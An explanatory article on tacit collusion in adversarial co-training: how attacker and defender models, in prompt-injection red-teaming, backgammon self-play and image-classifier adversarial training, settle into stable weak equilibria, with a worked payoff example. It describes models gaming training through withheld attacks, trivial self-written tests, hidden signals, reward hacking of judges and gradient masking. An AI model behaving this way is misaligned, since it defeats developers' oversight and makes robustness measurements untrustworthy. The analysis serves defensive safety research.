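# Tacit collusion between jointly trained attacker and defender models

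## What tacit collusion between an attacker and a defender means

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs that cause it to fail. People can write those inputs by hand, developers can reuse a collection of old ones, or a second model, the attacker, can learn to produce new ones that break the first model, the defender. In co-training, both models learn in the same run and adapt to each other. Co-training is attractive because it keeps producing useful attacks. Once the defender has learned to handle an attack, that attack stops earning reward, and further training moves the attacker towards something else.

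Tacit collusion is a failure of co-training in which the two models settle into a stable pattern. The attacker keeps to attacks that carry little penalty, and the defender keeps to a defence that handles those attacks and not much else. Both score higher than they would in an all-out contest. The pattern arises without intent or communication between the models. Few attacks succeed in training, so the record looks good, but an outsider who does not face the same rewards and penalties can still break the defender. The term comes from economics, where it describes firms that keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

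### One round of co-training

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example from the AI company OpenAI. The attacker writes mostly prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material, such as a web page or an email, that the defender reads while doing a job for a user. Each round, the training program draws a task and picks one defender from a group of models that are learning at the same time. It chooses where the attack will go, typically in the response of a tool that the defender calls, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering a part of the task that a real intruder couldn't reach, and a rejected attack scores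 0. The program inserts a valid attack at the chosen place, lets the defender continue from there and scores the result for each side. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The judge is the model or program that scores the attacks. It may be a short program that checks whether a secret leaked, or another language model that reads the exchange and grades it. The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge scores as making the defender fail.

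Other projects arrange the updates differently. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) freezes one model while the other learns and swaps them after a set number of steps. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model that plays both roles under different instructions, a form of self-play. Both projects mix harmless requests with harmful ones, because a defender trained only on attacks could earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

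### Zero-sum games and the training game

Game theory describes a contest by its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy can include choosing at random between actions, such as bluffing in one hand out of ten.

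Two-player zero-sum games are attractive for safety work because of the minimax theorem. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains that every finite game of this kind has an optimal mixed strategy, which guarantees its player a certain value whatever the opponent does. A defender playing this strategy has a worst-case guarantee that no attack the game allows, from its training partner or anyone else, can do better against it than the equilibrium value.

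Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. If their attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the reward model used for scoring. Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, which scores −1 for the defender. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. But a defender that refuses every request scores at least 0, so the defender could do better by switching to refusal, and the pair would not be at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues note that the result describes an equilibrium and does not show that training will reach one.

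An exactly zero-sum game also leaves the players no joint gain to share. The payoffs always add to zero, so if the attacker scores higher in one outcome than in another, the defender scores lower by the same amount. No outcome is better for both players than another, so mutual restraint cannot benefit them both. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that cooperation offers two players in such a game no benefit. The argument also holds when the payoffs add to some other fixed number. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, for instance, the defender's reward on a harmful objective is 1 minus the judge's measure of the attack's success.

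According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), cooperation is impossible only when the players' interests are completely opposed, and the overwhelming majority of two-player situations contain some common interest. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas* drew the payoffs of two-player, two-action games at random and found that games close to constant-sum were rare. A small addition to either player's reward is enough to make a game no longer exactly zero-sum.

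Training procedures nearly always contain such additions. The training game is the game defined by everything the procedure actually rewards and penalises, as opposed to the contest the designer had in mind. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, write theirs out in full, and the structure is common. Each model receives its own reward minus its own KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from its original behaviour:

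attacker's payoff = R_att − β · KL_att

defender's payoff = R_def − β · KL_def

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities a model assigns to texts have moved from those of the model it started as. It is zero if nothing has moved and positive otherwise, and β sets how much each unit reduces a model's payoff. The penalty is meant to keep both models writing readable text. If the designer makes the rewards exact opposites, so that R_att = −R_def, the two payoffs add up to −β · (KL_att + KL_def), which is highest when neither model has moved. The training game is therefore not zero-sum, even though the rewards are, because both models can reduce their penalties by staying near their starting points.

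### Tacit collusion and comfortable equilibria

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion in economics as the ability of a few competing firms to coordinate, even without explicit agreement, to raise profits at the expense of consumers. The OECD describes it as coordination without communication, in which competitors recognise that their fortunes depend on one another. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) recounts that Q-learning pricing agents, simple programs that learn from trial and error, also reached prices above the competitive level without communicating.

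In co-training, tacit collusion is a stable pattern that the attacker and defender reach without agreement or communication, and that benefits both more than full competition would. A comfortable equilibrium is a related but separate idea. It is a point at which updates no longer push either model to change, although the defender still has weaknesses that an outside attacker could find. Tacit collusion that leaves the defender weak produces a comfortable equilibrium, but such an equilibrium can also arise without collusion. The pair can settle on a weak defence that gives the attacker no advantage because the attacker never found a better strategy.

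Economists disagree about what counts as collusion. Harrington, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), reserves the term for firms whose strategies reward a rival for keeping prices high and punish it for departing from them. The paper uses a broader definition that includes any prices above the competitive level. The broader, outcome-based definition is more useful for attackers and defenders, because a developer who wants a robust model has the same problem whether the attacker holds back to avoid retaliation or because strong attacks reduce its net reward. The strict definition still matters when choosing a remedy. Preventing the models from reacting to each other's past moves can end a pattern that depends on punishment, but not one that exists because strong attacks reduce the attacker's net reward.

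Deliberate collusion is a different subject. It includes a model pursuing a goal of its own, such as an attacker that withholds its best attacks so that training will not change the defender. It also includes models signalling to each other, such as an attacker that marks its prompts with an odd phrase the defender has come to recognise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government on AI agents that deal with one another across company boundaries, classifies collusion by how the agents coordinate. In explicit collusion, agents discuss their strategy openly. In steganographic collusion, they hide signals in word choice, in topics or in the size and timing of their actions. In tacit collusion, they converge solely by observing each other's actions. The report cautions that it uses "colluding" to describe a pattern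 of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent.

A developer who suspects the models of signalling to each other can read the transcripts, limit the channels through which the models affect each other, or reword the messages in transit. These measures don't help against tacit collusion, because there is no message to find and the rewards sustain the pattern. Tacit collusion also doesn't require foresight, since each update only has to raise a model's own score on the exchanges just played. Incentives that reach across training episodes can also produce it.

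Collusion also harms a different party in co-training than in pricing. A firm whose pricing program colludes usually profits, as Reid and colleagues point out, and its customers pay higher prices. In co-training, one developer normally owns both models and wants the defender to be strong, so collusion harms the developer, who is also best placed to look for it.

### A two-by-two example

A small game with illustrative numbers can produce the effect. The attacker can use easy or hard attacks, and the defender can learn a narrow or a broad defence. Easy attacks succeed 10% of the time against either defence. Hard attacks succeed 30% of the time against the narrow defence and 15% of the time against the broad one. In the plain contest, the attacker's payoff is the success rate and the defender's payoff is the negative of that rate. The training game also subtracts 0.25 from the attacker's payoff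 for using hard attacks and 0.05 from the defender's payoff for learning the broad defence.

| Attack | Defence | Attack success | Plain contest (attacker, defender) | Training game (attacker, defender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrow | 10% | 0.10, −0.10 | 0.10, −0.10 |
| Easy | Broad | 10% | 0.10, −0.10 | 0.10, −0.15 |
| Hard | Narrow | 30% | 0.30, −0.30 | 0.05, −0.30 |
| Hard | Broad | 15% | 0.15, −0.15 | −0.10, −0.20 |

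In the plain contest, hard attacks score better than easy ones against both the narrow defence (0.30 to 0.10) and the broad defence (0.15 to 0.10). Against hard attacks, the defender loses less with the broad defence (0.15) than with the narrow one (0.30). The only equilibrium is therefore hard attacks against the broad defence, with 15% of attacks succeeding. The broad defence also provides the worst-case guarantee, since neither kind of attack succeeds against it more than 15% of the time.

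The charges reverse both players' choices. The attacker now scores 0.10 with easy attacks against either defence, but with hard attacks it scores 0.05 against the narrow defence and −0.10 against the broad one. Against easy attacks, the broad defence stops nothing more than the narrow one and lowers the defender's score by 0.05. The only equilibrium is therefore easy attacks and a narrow defence. Both players score higher there than they would with hard attacks and a broad defence under the same charges. The attacker gets 0.10 instead of −0.10, and the defender gets −0.10 instead of −0.20.

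Measured attack success has meanwhile fallen from 15% to 10%. On a training chart, this looks the same as a defender becoming more robust. But an outsider faces no penalty for using hard attacks, and those attacks now succeed 30% of the time instead of 15%.

With the defender's charge held at 0.05, any attacker's charge below 0.05 leaves the original equilibrium in place, and any charge above 0.20 produces easy attacks and a narrow defence. In between, no single pair of choices is stable. Hard attacks make a broad defence worth its charge, but a broad defence makes hard attacks not worth theirs. When the attacker switches to easy attacks, the defender does better with a narrow defence, which makes hard attacks worthwhile again. The equilibrium is therefore a mixture. At a charge of 0.10, the attacker uses hard attacks a third of the time and the defender is broad two thirds of the time. Measured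 attack success is about 13%, while an outsider who uses only hard attacks succeeds 20% of the time. The outsider's success rate rises with the charge, from 15% at 0.05 to 30% at 0.20, so the damage begins before the attacker gives up hard attacks altogether. The measured rate is a poor guide to this damage. It drops from 15% to about 12% once the charge passes 0.05, climbs to about 17% as the charge approaches 0.20, and falls to 10% beyond 0.20, where the outsider does best.

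A penalty of 0.25 can arise even when β is small, because the penalty adds up over every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) that a model writes. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01. If the reward for a successful attack is 1, a penalty of 0.25 at that setting corresponds to 25 units of drift over the whole text, or 0.1 units per token in a text of 250 tokens. Whether hard attacks require that much drift is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between models.

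The example is not collusion under Harrington's strict definition, because the attacker does better with easy attacks whatever the defender does, so neither player has to threaten the other. It fits the broader definition because the outcome is stable, both players do better than in the hard contest, and a third party can exploit the result.

### Openings in a zero-sum design

The example depends on extra reward terms. Besides the KL penalty, these include rewards for keeping to a prescribed format, staying faithful to the original request and being helpful on harmless prompts. The helpfulness reward discourages broad defences, because a defender that also refuses some harmless requests loses part of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that counting their own formatting and faithfulness terms as payoffs would break the zero-sum structure. They instead treat these terms as constraints on which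 strategies the models may use, and argue that sufficiently large penalties keep the solution close to the equilibrium of the constrained game. This argument is reasonable for a formatting rule but weaker for a KL penalty, which in practice penalises the attacker more the further it moves towards unfamiliar attacks, without forbidding any of them.

The rule that an invalid attack earns nothing can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. If the checks reject more than two thirds of hard attacks, the 30% success rate against a narrow defence yields less than 0.10 on average, and easy attacks become the better choice. This does no harm if the checks reject only attacks that a real intruder could not carry out, but if they also reject workable attacks, the defender gets no practice against those.

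Removing every extra term from the rewards is not an obvious fix. Paulus and colleagues reject the exact zero-sum design because, they argue, it makes the attacker's task too simple: the attacker could win by driving the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Wallace and colleagues also typically use asymmetric rewards, with one check for whether the attack succeeds and another for whether the defender completes its task. If the attack fails and the defender also fails at its task, neither is rewarded, so the two scores do not add to a constant. These designs produce more sensible attacks, but the zero-sum argument no longer applies to them.

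Weak search can lead to a comfortable equilibrium even when the payoffs are exact opposites. An equilibrium is defined over all the strategies a player could use, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs that the model has actually produced. In the plain contest of the example, an attacker that never produces a hard attack gets no signal that hard attacks would earn more. The defender loses 0.10 with either defence, so training doesn't push it towards the broader one. This comfortable equilibrium involves no collusion, since the attacker earns 0.10 instead of the 0.15 it would earn under full competition. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar problem on the attacker's side in preliminary experiments with a single defender, where attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Attacker collapse, meaning the loss of variety, strength or validity during training, became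 less of a problem when they added many defenders with different strengths.

With shared weights, one set of adjustable numbers serves both roles, so what the model learns in one role can affect its behavior in the other. Paulus and colleagues argue that this can lead to degenerate solutions, such as an attacker that refuses to write harmful attacks. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar danger for a single model that writes both programs and the tests for them. If the model can see its own program, it can write trivial tests, and the reward for passing them makes up for the penalty for weak testing. They call this self-collusion. It requires no message or intention, and unlike in the two-by-two example, a single learner receives the scores of both sides.

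A faulty judge leaves the game zero-sum but makes its scores misleading. If the judge fails to recognise some class of harmful answers, the defender loses nothing by giving them and the attacker gains nothing by eliciting them. The two scores still add to zero, but training neither exposes nor fixes the weakness. The theorem of Liu and colleagues also still holds, because it guarantees safety only as the reward model scores it. Paulus and colleagues regard judges that grade one answer at a time as especially open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score should measure. Their judge instead chooses the better of two answers. Comparisons may well be more reliable than absolute grades, but a judge that cannot recognise a flaw in either answer will not find it by comparing them.

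## Self-taught game players that keep their games easy

In the 1990s, researchers found a version of this problem in programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Such a program learns only from the positions that its own play produces. If both sides keep returning to the same few kinds of game, the program gets no practice at other kinds, and a human or another program can beat it in those.

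In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM reported an exception. A neural network that learned backgammon by playing thousands of games against itself surpassed one that had learned from a human expert's moves, and a later version, TD-Gammon, reached world-master level. Tesauro used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the network after each move to bring its forecast of the result closer to its later forecasts. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that the success was mostly due to backgammon itself and to self-play. To test this, they replaced Tesauro's method with about the simplest one available.

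In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their pieces in opposite directions around a board of 24 points. Landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to start again. Once the two sides have passed each other, the players simply race to clear their pieces from the board. The game can't end in a draw.

### A champion and its mutants

The network took in 197 numbers describing a position, passed them through 20 hidden units and produced a single score for the position. To choose a move, the program scored the position after every legal move and picked the move with the highest score. The network's 3,980 weights all started at zero. In each generation, the training program added random noise to the current network, the champion, to make a challenger, and the two played each other. At first, a challenger that won more than half the games replaced the champion. The networks improved quickly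 and then "sank into mediocrity". Pollack and Blair blamed luck, because it can take hundreds of games to show which of two nearly equal players is better, so a poor challenger could replace the champion after a few good rolls.

They made two changes. The players now met in pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, so that two identical networks would always win one each. A winning challenger also no longer replaced the champion, but only pulled it a small distance:

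new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

The challenger is the champion plus noise, so when the champion loses, the new champion is the old one plus a twentieth of that noise. It therefore makes most of the same decisions.

A challenger initially had to win three games out of four. Pollack and Blair tested the champion against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences and that they did not use in training. The champion's win rate against PUBEVAL rose from 0 to about 33% over the first 20,000 generations and then began to falter. Meanwhile, challengers succeeded more and more often. Small changes to a mature network do not change most of its moves, so its mutants play nearly as well and need only a little luck to win a short match. Judged by the number of successful challenges, the champion would have seemed to be improving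 when it was actually drifting.

To stop the drift, Pollack and Blair raised the requirement to five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and to seven out of eight after 70,000. The champion at generation 100,000 won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, and their best players won about 45%.

Ten more runs on the same schedule produced only one competitive player. Closer examination suggested that in the other nine the bar had risen before challengers were winning often enough, which lowered their success rate further. Pollack and Blair then raised the bar only when the challengers' success rate, averaged over 1,000 generations, passed 15%. All ten runs under this rule produced competitive players, though none quite matched the original. The nine failed runs came close to a comfortable equilibrium without any collusion, because challengers could rarely clear the bar and so training put little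 pressure on a weak champion to change.

### The meta-game of learning

Pollack and Blair analysed training as a second game played around the game being learned, and called it the meta-game of learning. A teacher asks questions and a student answers them. Each tries to raise its own payoff through its choice of questions or answers and, to a limited extent, by modifying itself. The teacher's goal is to expose and correct the student's weaknesses, while the student's goal is to placate the teacher and avoid further correction.

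In the backgammon runs, the challenger is the teacher, because it is rewarded with an adjustment of the weights when it finds a weakness, and the champion is the student. Their questions and answers consist of positions, dice rolls and moves. The student's actual learning is measured in an outside environment, which may differ from the teacher. The designer has to find payoffs for teacher and student that keep the student's score in that environment rising. Describing the players as having goals is only a convenience, since weights persist unless training revises them, and any habit that makes revision rarer therefore persists too.

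If the teacher's payoff rises with the student's, the teacher does best by asking questions the student can already answer. Pollack and Blair see the same pattern in schools, where a student who gets everything right gives the teacher good evaluations for not asking harder questions. Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, applied the analysis to tutoring software and warned that a tutor rewarded for correct answers may stick to familiar material.

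Fully opposed payoffs cause a different problem, because the teacher does best by asking questions the student is sure to get wrong. If every answer the student can produce fails, they all get the same score, and the student can't learn from it. Sklar and colleagues expected a tutor rewarded for wrong answers to ask questions well beyond the student's ability. The minimax theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show how a weak learner could reach the best strategy.

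An experiment with fixed opponents gives this part of the theory some support. Pollack and Blair had the current champion and a mutant each play the same fixed network with the same dice, and adjusted the weights only when the champion lost all its games and the mutant won all of its own. The fixed opponents were the champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the original run. Learning against the weakest was fast while the chance of winning was around 50% and slowed as that chance rose. Against the strongest, it was very slow at first and sped up as the chance of winning rose towards 50%. Using the current champion as the opponent worked better than using any of the three fixed ones. Each result was averaged over four runs.

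The update rule partly explains this pattern. It allowed a change only when one network lost and a nearly identical one won, which is most likely when both have roughly even chances. One-sided matches might hinder another learning rule less.

### Mediocre stable states

Two learners that teach each other can keep the questions at a suitable level, but they can also find ways to avoid correction. In chess or tic-tac-toe, the student can play for a draw or steer every game towards one style, which limits where the teacher can look for a weakness. If the rules forbid draws, the two can take turns making poor early moves that give the other an easy win. Pollack and Blair call these outcomes mediocre stable states and regard them as Nash equilibria of the meta-game. In an earlier paper, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, they describe such a state as "a long term cooperation which merely mimics competition",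 and point out that a single network playing both sides could alternately throw games to itself.

Chess and backgammon are zero-sum, but the training game also counts revisions, so both players can gain together. Suppose, for illustration, that training revises the loser of every game, and that a player's payoff is −1 when training revises it and 0 otherwise. The two players' payoffs then add up to −1 in a decisive game and 0 in a draw. Evenly matched players who play to win average −0.5 each per game, while players who always draw average 0. If one of the drawing players starts playing to win and the games become decisive, its average drops to −0.5. Drawing is therefore an equilibrium of the training game, however weak both players are.

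Trading wins would not help players under a rule where every loss brings a revision, but it would under the rule Pollack and Blair used in their early generations. The champion changed only if a challenger won at least three of four games, and players who trade wins finish with two each.

In the backgammon runs, the challenger is a slightly altered copy of the champion, so any weakness they share remains whichever of them wins. The two have this in common even though they look like pure opponents, with one gaining the adjustment that the other avoids.

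Blair and Pollack explain in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* how such a shared habit can take hold. They divide a game's positions into two regions, X and Y. Steering into X makes skill at X more useful, and skill at X makes steering there more advantageous, so a learner can end up rarely playing in Y. A second learner can break this loop, because steering into X no longer gives an advantage once the opponent is good at X. But if the opponent also steers into X, a longer loop forms in which each player's habits and skills reinforce the other's. Whether play narrows depends on which loop is stronger.

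The longer loop requires both players to influence the course of the game, as they do in chess. In red-teaming, the attacker mostly controls it. An attacker–defender pair should therefore be less prone to this form of narrowing than a pair of chess programs, unless some other reward or penalty keeps the attacker using the same kinds of attack. This protection is also weaker when one model plays both roles, as when a code model writes trivial tests for its own programs.

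Players can keep beating one another in cycles without improving, even in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, a learner that always switches to whatever beats its opponent's last choice will cycle forever. Pollack and Blair use this game to illustrate such cycles, yet they write that the cycles are specific to games that are not zero-sum. They also cite a proof that "appropriate use of self-play" converges to optimal play in zero-sum games, but that result depends heavily on what counts as appropriate.

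### Why backgammon might be an exception

Pollack and Blair hypothesize that backgammon blocks each way self-taught players could settle into a mediocre stable state. Draws are impossible. The dice take play into positions neither side chose, which makes it hard to keep to a narrow style. Players can get from almost any position to any other, so no single move limits the rest of the game to one set of positions. Losing on purpose is also unreliable, since a few rolls can turn a seemingly lost position into a win.

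Pollack and Blair don't think randomness is enough. They note that other researchers had added it to deterministic games, generally without success, and they contrast backgammon with Monopoly, which also uses dice. An early lead in property tends to grow in Monopoly, while the result in backgammon stays uncertain until the two sides have passed each other.

To measure this reversibility, Pollack and Blair had their generation-100,000 network play itself. For each move number from 0 to 120, they collected 100 games in which the two sides were still in contact, and estimated the chance of winning from each position by playing it out with 200 different dice sequences. The chance was near 50% early on and typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while contact lasted. The variance of the result roughly indicates how much a player can learn from a win or loss. It is 0.25 for an even game and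 about half as much, 0.13, when the chance of winning is 15% or 85%.

These measurements describe the game as this network played it, and Pollack and Blair concede that stronger players might see fewer reversals. They ran no experiment that isolates the effect of reversibility on collusion. They did not apply the same algorithm to a less reversible game, or to backgammon with the influence of the dice reduced, and they report no collusive pattern that the dice then broke up. The fixed-opponent experiment compares self-play with other ways of learning backgammon, so it can't identify which features of backgammon matter.

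Blair and Pollack looked for common features in a second success, Karl Sims's virtual creatures, which evolved in a simulated physical world while competing for control of a cube. Some learned to push their opponent away from the cube, and others covered it up. Blair and Pollack list four features that may discourage collusion: the ability to get from any state to any other, a continuous range of situations, randomness, and many independent ways to improve. They attribute only the first and last to both games. Without a matched set of games in which self-play failed, the list is more useful for forming hypotheses than for testing them.

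### Tesauro's objection

The argument that self-play succeeded mainly because of the properties of backgammon depends on simple hill-climbing having matched Tesauro's 1992 networks. Pollack and Blair believed it had, but Tesauro had never tested those networks against PUBEVAL. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), he tested them over 10,000 games. His network with 20 hidden units, nearly identical in structure to Pollack and Blair's, won almost 56% of its games, while theirs had won 40–45%. Even his network with 10 hidden units won about 51%. He estimated the gap at roughly 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

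Tesauro suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a linear policy, one that adds up the features of a position without considering how they combine. PUBEVAL is built from linear functions, so a network that had learned more than a linear policy should be able to beat it. When he repeated the experiment, his best score was 41%, and the weights were still very small when improvement stopped, a condition in which a network of this type behaves almost linearly.

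He called the method a clear contribution to its field and did not discuss the meta-game. His figures nevertheless weaken the claim that the learning method was inessential, and they make the plateau harder to interpret. A player that levels off at 40% may have settled into a mediocre stable state, or its learning rule may have been unable to find anything better. Testing against an outside opponent such as PUBEVAL can show that a self-taught player is weak, but not which of these explanations is correct.

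### Collusion and stagnation in other games

The idea of trading wins comes from Angeline's 1994 work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a standard version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Players who take turns defecting average 2.5 points, less than they would get by cooperating. If a lone defector got 7 points instead, taking turns would average 3.5 and beat steady cooperation. Angeline called this arrangement non-mutual cooperation, although any single round of it looks like one player exploiting the other.

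Ficici, Angeline and Pollack's work also supported the view that agents trained against a fixed opponent tend to learn that opponent's behaviour and may settle for a poor solution. Two populations that learn together can start an arms race instead, but Ficici and Pollack found that populations able to avoid interacting may converge on a mediocre stable state. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still lists an equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating as a key difficulty of co-evolution, citing Ficici and Pollack's 1998 paper.

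One proposed remedy was more varied opponents. Hornby and Mirtich (1999), in *Comparing Diffuse and True Coevolution in a Physics-Based World*, noted that earlier work with "true" coevolution had found that populations tend to enter mediocre states. They compared it with "diffuse" coevolution, a term from biology for adapting to many species at once instead of to a single partner. Agents from the diffuse tournaments were less specialised, which suggests a broader defence but does not necessarily make them stronger players. Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1997) proposed using the internet to set evolving programs for Tron, a simple video game, against thousands of human users, whose play did not derive from the programs' own.

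## Image classifiers that learn to weaken their own attacker

Self-taught board-game programs could avoid correction because both players influenced which positions came up. An image classifier can avoid correction even when its attacker is a fixed formula. The formula calculates each attack from the classifier's weights, so training that changes the weights also changes the attacks. Some changes weaken the attacks so much that the classifier appears robust, although other attacks still fool it.

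The attacks are adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label.

### The worst nearby image and a one-step substitute

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low on the worst nearby version of every training image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

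Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. A common limit on δ is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value of a pixel change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Formally, the problem is a zero-sum game, because the attacker chooses δ to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting θ.

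Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, so training has to approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in several small steps. Each step calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has passed the limit. Every step needs another pass through the network, so training takes a lot of compute.

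The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) covers the whole distance in one step:

δ_FGSM = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases, and the sign function keeps only the direction. If the loss were linear in the image within the allowed range, a change δ would raise it by the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. That sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, which is what FGSM does. FGSM therefore finds the worst case when the gradient is constant throughout the range, but it can fall far short of it when the gradient changes.

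### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that replacing the true maximum with the one-step attack changes the problem being solved. A sufficiently flexible classifier can now reach a low training loss in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that no nearby image has a high loss:

L(x_FGSM) ≈ maximum of L over nearby images ≈ 0

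Or it can have a loss surface that misleads the attack, so that bad images exist nearby but the single step doesn't reach them:

L(x_FGSM) ≪ maximum of L over nearby images

Suppose an image has a single pixel value and a loss of 0.1. Raising the value reduces the loss slightly at first, then increases it to 4 at the edge of the allowed range. Lowering the value keeps the loss near 0.1. Because of the initial dip, the gradient at the image points toward lower values, so FGSM moves to the lower edge of the range, where the loss is about 0.1. The model therefore shows almost no weakness during training, although the worst nearby image has a loss of 4.

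When a classifier learns to weaken the attack it is trained against, researchers call the effect gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which the classifier learns to resist one kind of attack but does not weaken it. They compare gradient masking to reward hacking.

### Evidence that the attack grows weaker

To test this, Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 image classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The training used a one-step attack, a variant of FGSM that pushes an image towards the label the classifier considers least likely. On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from this attack with the loss from a multi-step attack. The one-step attack reached an average of 19% of the multi-step loss against an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% against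 the adversarially trained version. The attack was weaker because the adversarially trained version's gradients pointed in less useful directions, not because they were smaller. They were larger on average than the ordinary version's (0.17 against 0.10).

Tramèr and colleagues then tested the adversarially trained model on 10,000 images and found that attacks made without knowledge of its weights worked better than attacks that used them. The model's error rate was 22.0% on unaltered images. One-step attacks calculated from its own gradients raised this only to 26.6%, while attacks calculated from an undefended Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%.

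The attacks calculated from the adversarially trained model were also weaker against models without adversarial training. They caused an undefended Inception ResNet v2 to misclassify 30.8% of images, compared with 38.0% for attacks from the ordinary Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues describe such examples as easy even for undefended models, though "easier" may be more accurate, since that model misclassified only 19.6% of unaltered images. If adversarial training had only made the defender better at resisting strong attacks, the attacks calculated from it would not have become weaker against other models.

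A small change to the attack restored most of its strength. Tramèr and colleagues first moved each image a short distance in a random direction, then calculated the gradient there, away from the distorted area around the original. The error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so near the original image, a random step helped the attack more than a step based on the model's gradient. For an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps worked better than the random start (41.6% against 37.5%), which suggests that the degree of masking varies between models.

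Two later experiments followed the weakening during training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and tracked the loss on attacked images divided by the loss on the originals. With FGSM, the ratio rose at first, then fell quickly, and after about 2,000 updates it dropped below 1, meaning that the attack now made images easier to classify. With a multi-step attack, the ratio rose and levelled off. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the same researchers trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts after 4,000 updates, but by 60,000 updates FGSM raised it far less than PGD did.

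### Catastrophic overfitting

The change can be abrupt. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a PreAct-ResNet18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the training images, accuracy against FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images, while accuracy against ten-step PGD on the test images collapsed. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) had named this pattern catastrophic overfitting. The classifier overfits to FGSM, the weaker attack, rather than to the training images, and it rarely recovers by itself.

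Andriushchenko and Flammarion give figures for a similar run, in which the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. The one-step FGSM attack had been an excellent substitute for the stronger PGD attack early in training, but that did not guarantee it would remain one.

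Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training and saved the weights much more often than once per epoch. Robustness collapsed over about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack and a PGD attack went from pointing in similar directions (a cosine of 0.82) to unrelated ones (0.00). In effect, the classifier was now training on unaltered images. After the collapse, its accuracy was still 86% against a three-step attack, although a ten-step attack could break it.

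Pan also measured the loss along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that training does almost nothing to reverse the drift. The training loss wasn't noticeably lower at the collapsed weights than at the robust ones, which differs from the account in which a classifier is rewarded for disabling its attacker.

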